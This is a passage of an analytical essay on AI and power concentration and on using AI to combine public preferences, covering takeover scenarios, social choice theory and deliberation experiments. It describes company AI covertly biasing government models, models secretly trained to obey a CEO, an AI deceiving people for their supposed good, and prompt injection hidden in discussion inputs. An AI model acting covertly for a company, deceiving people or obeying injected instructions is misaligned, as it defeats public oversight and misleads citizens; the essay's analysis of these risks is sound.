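Hadshar's profile combines the fast and slow routes. She describes seizures of power, economic forces, and *epistemic interference*, meaning anything that makes it harder for people to understand what is happening and act together. Each could reinforce the others. For instance, a company that dominates the economy can afford more lobbying, and people who rely on its AI for advice may not learn that the lobbying is working.

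She illustrates this with an invented company, Apex AI, which automates AI research in 2029. The US government, fearing China, puts all American AI development under a secret council and gives Apex three of its nine seats. By 2032, AI companies provide most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's economic models predict that this would let China overtake the United States and cause an economic collapse. Those models run on Apex's systems, which subtly favour the company. The proposal goes no further. By 2035, the executives could take over openly but don't need to. Hadshar also thinks elections might continue in a world like this without having much influence.

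Nobody in this scenario has to use force, so police and soldiers never get an order they could refuse. The president could ask for a second opinion, but less advanced AI models can't detect the bias in Apex's models. The scenario therefore depends on one company, or a few, having much better AI than everyone else.

### Companies that overtake governments

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains how one company could get that far ahead. Cotra writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, but that if AI greatly accelerated AI research, the same few months could produce a much larger difference in what their systems can do.

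If AI's abilities, on some measure, doubled every four months, a company three months ahead of its closest rival would have a system about 1.7 times as capable. If AI research shortened the doubling time to two weeks, the same lead would make its system about 90 times as capable. Progress may not speed up this much, and doublings on a test don't translate directly into power. But the example shows that a three-month lead might matter much more later than it does now.

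Cotra expects that police forces, auditors and armies will increasingly need AI to protect people from other AI. If one company's AI were far better than any other, a government would have to rely on it even for protection against that same company. The company could train the AI to obey the chief executive while appearing to serve the government. The company could also keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

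Sam Altman has described a similar outcome, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). One of his three possible endgames for superintelligence is a company powerful enough to shut out all its rivals and "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Altman heads a leading company, and his list shows that he takes this outcome seriously, but not that he expects or wants it.

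Cotra doubts that governments should try to keep several companies level. That would be hard to arrange, and a tighter race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. Companies would also need internal controls so that a chief executive couldn't secretly have a model trained differently, and a third party would have to check that they complied.

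Cotra's proposal to make companies sell their models is meant to reduce the danger from a few people, but it would also increase the danger from the many others who gain access. Hadshar notes that wide access to dangerous AI could help people make biological weapons, and that this risk would be much lower if only one group had it.

Popular versions of the argument appear on both the left and the right, and mostly concern who has power now. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in the left-wing magazine Truthdig, Torres (2026) argues that AI companies talk about respecting democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent. Joel Kotkin, a writer on cities and class with many conservative readers, warned in *The Coming of Neo-Feudalism* (2020) that a few technology oligarchs were gaining a position like that of medieval lords as the middle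 class declined. He also blames a "clerisy" of academics, journalists and officials who give the new order its ideas. People who share Kotkin's view may therefore distrust the experts whom others would ask to regulate the companies.

Torres's complaint about consent would be reasonable even if no company ever tried to govern anyone, so it is not evidence that one will. People can make dangerous decisions for others without being able to command an army or cancel an election, but the argument that AI would help someone become an autocrat depends on that person gaining such power.

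### Whether AI would replace the people who can refuse

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the premise that AI will soon replace officials and soldiers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argue that a technology changes society only as fast as people and organisations can adapt to it, however quickly it improves in the laboratory. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would include much military work.

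Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists a similar outcome among those that might follow the arrival of AGI. In that scenario, progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up, the effects on the real world come slowly, and governments cope easily.

Slow adoption would make a sudden coup much less likely, but it would not rule one out, because a plotter might need to automate only a few units near the capital. Some governments also want to move fast. Gunitsky reports that this year the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years, though organisations often miss such targets. Slow adoption is an even weaker objection to the argument about gradual disempowerment, because people could still lose their leverage over fifty years. They would have more time to respond, though, which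 matters if the main danger is that institutions can't keep up.

Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier accept that autocrats are automating their governments but deny that this will free them from unreliable subordinates. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and rulers can't judge this work themselves. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and sometimes replaced them. An engineer who made a deal with a rival could delay a warning or hide a threat without the ruler or their aides noticing.

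Russia's treatment of its technology workers supports this view. When they began leaving the country after February 2022, the government let them defer conscription, exempted their companies from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. If the government could easily have replaced these workers, it would have had less reason to offer them benefits.

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI, so they would also depend on renting it from abroad. In June, an American export-control order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut off both models for all customers until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month. A ruler whose police relied on one of these models would have lost access to it for weeks.

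The argument about engineers and foreign suppliers is strong for now but may not last. In the invented example, the president's chances improved because only two people still had to agree, and a handful of engineers would be a similarly small group. A ruler could pay them well and watch them closely. If AI learned to maintain itself, the ruler might not need them. Gunitsky thinks that won't happen in the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it would happen soon. Anyone who expects superintelligence should probably agree with the researcher, because maintaining software is among the first things a superintelligence could do.

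Jie (Jason) Lian's "Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem" (Journal of Democracy, October 2026) makes a similar point about enforcement. AI gives autocrats unprecedented powers of surveillance, including cameras that can identify protesters. But autocrats still need people to make arrests and use force, and those people can shirk, defect or disobey. An autocrat would need capable robots to replace the police, so progress in chatbots is weak evidence of when this dependence will end.

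*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, partly because "machine loyalty" is only a simulation of loyalty to a nation or party. This matters less if the machine reliably obeys, because a dictator needs obedience more than devotion. But if the simulation can fail, the dictator has armed something that may turn against the regime. Estimates such as nonplus's exclude this possibility by assuming that people have solved alignment. Hadshar thinks the fear of misaligned AI could deter people from trying to seize power with it.

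### Whether a few people could keep the best AI to themselves

If several companies have equally good AI, none has exclusive access. Competition also comes from *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Sebastian Raschka calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the best of them was about three months behind the best publicly available closed model. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

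These gaps cover only AI that companies have released, and Hadshar points out that companies already use some models without making them public. Downloading a model also doesn't provide the data centres needed to run millions of copies, so the best-equipped company or government could still have far more AI workers than anyone else. And if Cotra is right that research will speed up, a three-month lead could matter much more later than it does today. Someone who expects only a modest speedup can reasonably be much less worried about a single company.

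Competition gives even less protection against a head of government. A president who wanted loyal AI soldiers would need only AI good enough to replace the people who might disobey, even if companies had better AI. Open-weight models could even help, because no foreign supplier could shut them off. They solve the problem of renting AI from abroad that Gunitsky describes, although the ruler would still need engineers to run them.

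In *AI and democracy*, Lionel Page (2026) challenges the assumption that AI will mostly benefit people who are already powerful. He describes a good scenario in which citizens use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements. Such checking now takes time and expertise, and AI could make it easy. It would help voters wherever politicians need their votes, and it might help people notice a slow loss of influence before it went too far. It would not stop a ruler who no longer depended on them, because people can know that their government is lying and still have no way to remove it.

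Another objection is that governments can stop companies, so a company's leader could not gain control without the state's consent. This is the main reason nonplus gives company leaders only about 8%. The American order in June shows that a government can already make a leading company withdraw its best models. Cotra would reply that the government might later depend on the company for defence, or learn too late what the company had built. If so, officials would need to act while they could still do without the company's AI.

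Even where government control of AI companies succeeds, it shifts the danger to the government itself. A government that can order a company to shut off its models can also press it for help. A democratic leader working with a leading AI company is one of the two routes to rule by a few that nonplus considers most likely. Government control is therefore reassuring only while courts, legislators and voters can still restrain whoever controls the government.

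## Whether many people's wishes can be combined into one voice

Anyone who expects AI to speak for humanity assumes that a population has a common will. Even three people who have said exactly what they want may not have one. Suppose a town can afford one project, and three voters rank the options.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (school) | B (clinic) | C (bridge) |
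| 2 | B (clinic) | C (bridge) | A (school) |
| 3 | C (bridge) | A (school) | B (clinic) |

Suppose three voters are deciding whether their town should build a school, a clinic or a bridge. Voters 1 and 3 prefer the school to the clinic, voters 1 and 2 prefer the clinic to the bridge, and voters 2 and 3 prefer the bridge to the school. Whatever the town builds, two of the three voters would have preferred the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this cycle in 1785, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

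The order of voting then decides the result. A chair who wants the school can put the clinic against the bridge first. The clinic wins, then loses to the school. Starting with the school against the clinic leads to the bridge, and starting with the school against the bridge leads to the clinic. The chair can get any of the three results without changing anyone's mind or miscounting a vote. An AI that knew all three voters' preferences perfectly would find the same cycle, so if it announced that the town wanted a school, it would be choosing for the town.

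### Arrow's theorem

Majority voting between pairs is only one way to combine preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any method could do better. The method has to turn each person's ranking of the options into one ranking for the group, with ties allowed, and he wanted it to meet five conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, never a cycle.
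- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group's ranking does too.
- There is no one person whose preferences the group's ranking always follows, whatever everyone else wants.
- The group's ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that no method meets all five when a group of two or more people has at least three options.

Pairwise majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a voter's ranking, fails the last condition. Suppose three voters rank four candidates, with points running from four for first place down to one for last. One voter ranks them A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about whether A is better than B.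 Borda reportedly said that he intended his method for honest people, but the first voter could make A win by lying about where B ranks.

Arrow proved that no method can guarantee all five conditions for every set of rankings people might hold, which leaves open that groups can sometimes agree. Some political theorists conclude that government by the will of the people is an illusion, while others think the conditions are too strict.

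Reasonable voting methods can pick different winners from the same votes. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, give an example with seven people. Four rank the candidates a, b, c, two rank them b, c, a, and one ranks them c, b, a. Candidate a has the most first choices, but b wins a Borda count by 9 points to 8. An AI asked what these seven people want would have to choose a counting rule before it could answer.

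### What more information can change

An AI that already knew everyone's real preferences would remove the incentive to lie about them. That would make the Borda count more attractive, but Arrow's theorem would still apply, because it holds even if everyone is honest.

Cycles also become impossible when the options lie on one line and each person has a favourite point on it, liking options less the further they are from that point in either direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three bears choosing the temperature of their porridge. Papa wants it as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby likes it warm but prefers hot to cold. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting always produces a ranking and the middle voter's favourite wins, so the bears get warm porridge.

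Discussion can sometimes bring people's preferences closer to this pattern, so an AI that helped people discuss an issue might make a common answer easier to find. It couldn't guarantee one, because some options, such as a school, a clinic and a bridge, can't be put in a natural order the way tax rates can.

People could also grade each option from "excellent" to "terrible" instead of only ranking them. Ordering the options by their median grade satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, adapted to grades, but this works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If their standards might differ widely, a result similar to Arrow's applies. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even exact measurements of how strongly each person feels aren't enough unless one person's feelings can be compared with another's.

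A superintelligence might make those comparisons far better than Multivac's instruments did in Asimov's "Franchise", but someone would still have to decide how to combine the numbers. Suppose one plan leaves three people with well-being of 9, 9 and 2, and another leaves them with 6, 6 and 5. The first has the higher total, 20 against 17, but the second is better for whoever is worst off. No measurement can show whether the total or the well-being of the worst-off person matters more. Designers would also have to decide what to measure. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that what people say they want, what is good for them and what they want all things considered can differ.

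### One statement that most people can accept

One way to build a public voice is to look for a text that people with different views can all endorse. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that works this way. Each participant writes an opinion on a question. One language model drafts possible group statements, for example 32 of them, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes and returns the winning statement. Participants then criticise it, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

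The Habermas Machine is also subject to Arrow's theorem, because it turns many rankings into one result. Its voting rule would produce a tie for the town's three voters and three projects. Its advantage is that it can write new options, such as a smaller school with a clinic inside, which all three voters might accept.

New options don't always end a cycle, though. If three people vote on how to divide $90, every division loses to some other division. Two of them can replace an equal split with $45 each and nothing for the third. The third can then offer one of them $60 and keep $30, and those two will outvote the remaining person.

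Minorities can disappear from a common statement, especially in a large group. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking endorsement from thousands of people could produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then combining the tables' statements in two more stages. Participants could inspect the statements at every stage. But the seating plan could matter as much as the boundaries of electoral districts. If 300 residents shared a minority view and each table's statement followed its majority, they would lose at all 100 tables when seated three to a table, but win at 50 when seated six to a table.

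Designers can change the counting rule to protect minorities, but this has drawbacks too. Revel and Pénigaud describe a *bridging* rule, which favours statements with support across opposing groups. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one statement, while 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of another. The rule picks the second because its lowest support in either group is 30%, compared with 10% for the first. If the groups are the same size, the rule has chosen a statement that 32.5% of people approve of over one that 45% approve of.

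*Generative Social Choice* (2023) avoids having to combine everyone's wishes into one statement by producing several. If 100 people get five statements, any group of 20 with sufficiently similar views is entitled to one that represents it, but a group of 15 has no such guarantee. Larger minorities are represented, but the result is no longer one voice, and a parliament that received the five statements would still have to choose between them.

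Whoever chooses the question also has power over the answer. A system can find common ground on whether to lower the voting age to 16 even if most participants would rather talk about rent. Revel and Pénigaud think tools that accept open-ended answers could weaken this control, particularly if citizens' groups run them. Such tools would let people reject a question's framing, but a government could still choose which consultations to act on. The system's design also matters. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites an argument by the researcher Palomo Hernández that what a system optimises, what data it learns from and how it combines opinions reflect a view of what public discussion is for.

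### An AI delegate for each person

Another design represents each person separately and combines their wishes only through voting. In a short story in *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (2018), a citizen called Sylvia has a "voting avatar" that has learned from her past votes, emails and conversations. Each morning she can read the political agenda or ignore it while the avatar prepares her votes. *One Person, One Bot* (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI agent that reads each proposed law and votes according to its owner's preferences, which would make direct democracy possible in a large country.

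Hidalgo, in *Augmented Democracy*, argues that earlier attempts at direct democracy failed because people lacked time and attention, not a way to vote. Madrid let residents help decide how to spend €30 million, yet only a few proposals received more than a few dozen votes. He proposes "digital twins" that would learn their owners' preferences from questionnaires, corrections and, with permission, what the owners read and buy. Owners would choose the prediction algorithm from an open market and could change it at any time. He wants to begin with unofficial, non-binding experiments and says he does not propose to replace existing democracies.

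Delegates solve the problem of attention, but they don't make people's wishes fit together. Perfect delegates for the town's three voters would reproduce Condorcet's cycle. Voting on each bill separately creates another difficulty. Suppose a government's budget is balanced and three people hold these views:

| Voter | Spend more? | Raise taxes? | Keep the budget balanced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
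| 2 | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | No | Yes |

Each voter's position makes sense, but different majorities favor more spending, oppose higher taxes, and oppose borrowing. Delegates that followed their owners exactly would pass all three decisions.

The delegates could instead bargain over a whole package. That might produce a workable budget, but the terms would depend on what happened if talks failed. A delegate whose owner needed a welfare payment next week would have to concede more than one whose owner could wait. Hidalgo proposes a simpler way to reach a compromise, in which lawmakers would keep rewriting a bill until enough delegates supported it.

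That leaves considerable power with whoever writes the bills. Hidalgo would start with bills from professional politicians, though he thinks citizens or even algorithms could propose them later. The makers of the delegates could have power too. If 40% of voters used one company's algorithm, and a bias turned one in ten of their votes from no to yes, a bill with 47% support would pass with 51%. To prevent this, Hidalgo would spread data and algorithms among many providers, as with email, so that nobody controls the whole system. This works only if people choose different algorithms.

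A deeper objection is that people often form their views by arguing. Someone who opposes a new hostel for homeless people may change their mind after meeting a future resident, but an AI delegate trained on their past opinions would already have voted no. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) therefore argues that AI should help citizens express and understand views, not speak for them. Hidalgo replies that predicted votes could start debates, and that he never meant to leave democracy to a senate of digital twins.

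*Habermolt* (2026) presents a platform where AI agents deliberate for people who can't take part. This might bring more arguments into a decision. But if the agents persuade one another while the people they represent are absent, they may reach a compromise that none of those people has reason to accept.

### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* that a superintelligence should start from what humanity would want if people were better informed, could think faster, had become the people they hope to be and had spent longer maturing together. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone trying to help Fred would recognise that, in a sense, he wants box B. The Parliament of Angels applies a similar idea to each person's delegate, while Yudkowsky applies it to humanity as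 a whole.

The AI would act where many people's improved wishes agreed. It would consider how strong and clear a wish was as well as how many people held it, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. It would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If the wishes were too unpredictable or contradictory, it would stop and call a programmer, or shut down.

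Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete before he published it. He had come to think his rules about agreement might make a bad starting design too hard to change. He also did not intend the system as a permanent government. Its first job was to work out what people would want in its place, which might be a legislature or no such AI at all.

This design's answer to Condorcet's cycle rests partly on the hope that people would disagree less if they knew more. The voter who wants the bridge might change their mind after learning that the river floods. Where disagreement remained, the AI would leave the choice open. This avoids Arrow's requirement of a complete ranking, but it isn't neutral. If people remained divided over abortion, an AI that did nothing would leave the existing law in force.

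Critics doubt that people's wishes would converge. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea of a hidden goal for humanity and argues that people have the detailed moralities of their own cultures. *Positive Alignment* (2026) likewise does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. If people's wishes do not converge, a system that works as designed would do very little. It would be more dangerous if it reported agreement that did not exist, because nobody could check its conclusion against anything people had said. *Position* (2026) raises the related problem that the system might conclude a wiser humanity would approve of being deceived for its own good, and then deceive people.

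Yudkowsky saw the political danger in claiming to know people's true wishes. He wrote that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition while that person protests. He thought an AI called for different precautions, however, and considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. But a good judge might reject a good future. For example, he thought many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified to see interracial marriage in the America of 2000.

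He also admitted that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to prevent this with a bill of rights, because the programmers would then be imposing their own values on everyone. He guessed that humanity would add one itself. The programmers still have enormous influence, since they decide what counts as knowing more or being a better person before anyone's wishes are calculated.

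### A guide or a binding decision

Revel and Pénigaud argue that there is no finished collective will for an AI to discover. The same people may vote differently in secret than in public, and neither result is obviously the real one. If a government could claim that a system perfectly embodied the people's will, it could silence opponents in the name of a will they supposedly shared. An election shows only that the losers were outvoted, so nobody has to pretend that they secretly agree.

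A defender of AI could answer that elections also fail Arrow's conditions and record much less of what people think. Revel and Pénigaud reply that voters can understand how a ballot counts and hold elected politicians responsible, but can't see how a language model turned their words into a conclusion or hold the model responsible for it. They would therefore use AI summaries to guide public debate but not to make binding decisions.

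Even an AI that only guides people can mislead them if it hides that the winner depends on the voting rule. For the seven voters, it could report that candidate a wins on first choices and candidate b wins on points, and let them decide which rule to use. If it named only one winner, they could not tell that another common rule would have picked someone else.

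## Experiments in which AI speaks for a group

Researchers have tested several of these designs with real people. Participants often liked the statements that AI wrote for them, and AI predicted some of their choices fairly well. Hardly any of the results determined decisions outside the studies.

### Drafting a statement people can endorse

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts group statements from individual opinions, on 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. Groups of about five people considered three questions in roughly an hour, without speaking to one another. Participants had five minutes to write an opinion on each question, and wrote 65 words on average. After the system drafted group statements, participants ranked the drafts, criticised the winner and ranked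 revised versions. They then chose between the best first draft and the best revision, and picked the revision about two-thirds of the time.

To test whether people simply like a text better after working on it, Tessler and colleagues asked another 245 people to write criticisms, then compared revisions that used the criticisms with revisions that ignored them. Participants ranked the revisions that used their criticisms higher.

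The comparison with human mediators involved 75 groups of six, with one randomly chosen member of each acting as mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The margin was modest, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no round of criticism in which to improve their drafts. The AI's statements were about a fifth longer, though people agreed with them more even after allowing for length. Outside judges found the AI's statements clearer and more informative. They saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view, which are the qualities that matter most for a public voice.

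Discussion through the Habermas Machine also changed some people's minds. On average, the gap between the majority's and minority's shares of a group grew by about 8 percentage points. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority widens this gap by 40 points, so the average effect equals one such move in every five discussions. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. But Tessler and colleagues found a similar effect when the human mediator's statement won, so a good statement may matter more than who writes it.

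Minorities did better in the text than in the discussion. In groups that disagreed, the minority made up 29% of members on average. Its opinions carried 29% of the weight in first drafts and 36% in revisions, according to a computer analysis of the wording. But the majority gained members in 29–32% of discussions, and the minority in only 20–26%.

Tessler and colleagues then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the British population in age, ethnicity, region and other respects. Over three weekly sessions in 2023, support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit did not change. The Habermas Machine's statements showed no political slant that would explain the shifts. But the participants heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts,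 so a group could talk itself into a false belief. Support on asylum also went from a minority to a narrow majority, so anyone reporting what the public thinks could get opposite answers by measuring opinion before or after the discussion.

### Criticisms of the Habermas Machine

In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues attribute most of the system's success to the simulated election, in which it predicts how each participant would rank the statements and counts those rankings. But language models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English or another language, in which case the system would tend to choose statements that suit everyone else. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. With 1,000 participants, it would also be hard to tell whether a statement included opinions that nobody had expressed.

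Other critics object to the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argued in 2025 that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with the ideas of its namesake, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who did not think people should organise discussion around reaching consensus. Oleart and Palomo Hernández warned that such technical fixes take the politics out of public decisions and bypass the organisations that normally connect citizens to government. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in a discussion.

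Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated the objection about consensus, pointing out that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of their disagreement. This is a good defence of the Habermas Machine as a mediator, but it weakens any claim that the machine finds a common will, because someone can endorse the statement "we are divided over Brexit" without agreeing to a policy on Brexit.

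### Predicting what individuals would choose

An AI delegate would have to know what its owner wants without asking every time. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), includes a test of this that he first published with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers used a website called Brazucracia to choose between pairs of policies taken from the programmes of Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Jair Bolsonaro. The 267 participants made 8,719 choices among 67 policies, or about 33 each out of 2,211 possible pairs, so even these volunteers left more than 98% of the pairs unanswered.

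The researchers gave six language models extra training on the choices of half the participants. The models then predicted the choices of the other half from a short description of each person, including their age, sex, education, location and political views. The best model, Llama 2, was right 77% of the time and the next best, GPT-3.5 Turbo, 70%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also compared the models with a simple rule that left-wing participants always choose Lula's policies and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models were more accurate than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They were also right 65–77% of the time when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction. Voters evidently want some parts of a candidate's programme more than others, and a vote for president doesn't show which parts those are.

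A delegate that was right 77% of the time would vote against its owner's wishes on nearly one question in four. A delegate that learned from its owner's choices, as Hidalgo proposes, would probably do better than these models, which were given only a few facts about each person.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. The researchers calculated how often each policy won when participants compared it with another, first for all 267 people and then for random samples. The results from a 5% sample, or about 13 people, matched the full group's poorly, accounting for about 30% of the variation in them (R²). Adding a model's predictions for about 50 more people raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the predictions added only 7 to 10 percentage points, because the sample already matched the full group fairly well.

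This 75% measures how well two sets of results match, while the 77% for individuals is the share of correct guesses, so the two figures aren't comparable. Predictions for a group can be good even when many individual ones are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose 60 of 100 people support a bill and a model gets 23 of them wrong. If it misclassifies 12 supporters as opponents and 11 opponents as supporters, it predicts 59 votes in favour, close to the actual 60. If it misclassifies 23 supporters as opponents and makes no other errors, it predicts 37 votes in favour and a defeat for the bill.

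So errors matter for a group if they lean one way. In Brazil, all six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and graduates' choices more accurately than those of people without a degree. Some models also often changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two policies. The 267 volunteers included more liberals than conservatives, and the researchers did not try to estimate what Brazilians in general wanted. They concluded that language models were not ready for a full system of this kind. Newer models may do better, although tests of simulated survey respondents suggest that more capable models still have some biases.

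Gudiño-Rosero also built AI versions of Swiss political parties by giving AI agents the records of individual members of parliament from 2003 to 2023. The agents then discussed twelve laws that later went to a popular vote. Their statements often covered more of the views within a party than its official communications did, mainly for parties on the left and in the centre. But these fuller summaries don't commit a party to anything, whereas a party chooses what to leave out of its official position and voters can hold it to that position.

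His thesis also examines deliberate manipulation. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions to the AI in what looks like an ordinary contribution. A participant in an online discussion could use this to make the AI exaggerate support for their view or leave out someone else's. Unlike ballot stuffing, which requires many added votes, one successful instruction could change the entire group's statement.

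### Surveys without respondents

Some companies ask AI to predict how people would respond to a survey, a practice known as silicon sampling. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually strict test of this practice. An AI that reproduces the results of an old survey may only have memorized them, so the team registered its predictions in July 2026, before anyone had answered the questions.

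One experiment used a survey of Baltimore and the surrounding county. Researchers gave the language model GPT-4.1 demographic details for each of the 1,271 people who took part in 2025, along with that person's answers to 258 questions. The model then predicted how each person would answer 22 new questions. In 2026, 1,161 residents answered the same 22 questions. For 14 of them, the average predicted answer was within 0.10 of the actual average on a scale from 0 to 1. The model was also good at predicting which questions would divide city residents from county residents.

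The model made large errors on some questions. It predicted that 64% of people had opened a window in the past day, but only 37.5% had. It also predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for a shorter time than White residents, but the real difference was small and in the opposite direction. Such errors matter more in a survey about policing or rent, where they could mislead a government about what a minority needs.

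Simulated people also disagree with one another less than real people do. Bafna and colleagues found that the variance of answers, which is higher when answers differ more, averaged 0.06 for simulated residents and 0.10 for real ones. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) explains one cause. When researchers ask a model to answer as an individual, it strongly favours the most probable response. If 60% of people with a certain background support a new road, a model that always gives the most likely answer will report that all of them do. These errors don't cancel out, because they all turn opponents into supporters. The study also found that predictions were most accurate for political moderates and got worse towards either extreme.

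Besides being too alike within a group, simulated people can differ too much between groups. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared answers from four models with real people's answers to a large American survey and a survey of values in 63 countries. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% among simulated Americans. More capable models exaggerated such differences at least as much as a small one. A politician who relied on the simulated answers might conclude that the country was deeply divided over banks when supporters of both parties held much the same mixture of views.

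Chen and colleagues also found that none of the models did better than a simple table of the most common answer among real people with the same demographic characteristics. On the international survey, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the simpler methods. Such a table might also have matched the 77% in the Brazilian experiment, where the researchers compared their models with a rule based only on political orientation. But the Brazilian models had extra training on real participants' choices, which may have helped, while Chen and colleagues tested models that had only received instructions.

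Simulated surveys are least accurate for small groups. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), G. Elliott Morris and the polling firm Verasight found an average error of about 8 points for the main demographic groups, and errors of up to 15 points in Black respondents' disapproval of Donald Trump. About 3% of people answered "don't know", but the models almost never did. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, reports later tests in which the simulated results came within about 2 points of a real poll on Trump's approval rating but missed by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight has a commercial interest in these results because it sells surveys of real people, but the academic studies reached similar conclusions. If they are right, simulated surveys work best where pollsters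 already know the answer and are least reliable on new issues, where a government would most need them.

Simulated people who talk to one another also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, recreated 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle, starting each AI agent with one real participant's answer. About a fifth of the people never posted anything, while the agents almost always did. In the two comparisons that best corrected for such differences in participation, the agents reached full agreement 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. More agreement did not mean more correct answers. A logic puzzle isn't a political dispute, but the result suggests that on platforms such as *Habermolt*, where agents deliberate on behalf of absent people, a consensus may come from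 the models' tendency to agree.

Established pollsters have been cautious. Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to the local news report *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Gallup is studying simulated responses as a cheap way to test questions, and promises never to present them as answers from real people.

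### Large consultations

Pol.is avoids most of these problems because people write the statements and do the voting. Participants answer "agree", "disagree" or "pass" to short statements and can add their own. The program places people who vote alike close together on a map, divides them into groups, and finds statements that all the groups tend to support. Tessler and colleagues note that it handles votes much better than reasons. It can therefore show that two groups support the same rule without showing that they want it for incompatible purposes.

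Taiwan's consultation on Uber was part of vTaiwan, a process that volunteer programmers and the government set up together. Participants could add statements, but the organisers chose the subject. Officials and legislators chose to act on the results, which were not legally binding.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Pol.is to let members of the public write rules for an AI. Anthropic trains its models with a *constitution*, a list of principles that the models use to judge their own answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report that they recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

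The organisers made many decisions between the votes and the final constitution. They started the discussion with 21 statements of their own, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. They removed duplicates and statements they considered hateful, irrelevant or unclear, which left 275. Because the model they were training couldn't report anything, they removed a statement that AI should report illegal activity. Many AI agents can now send messages, so removing it today would be a policy decision.

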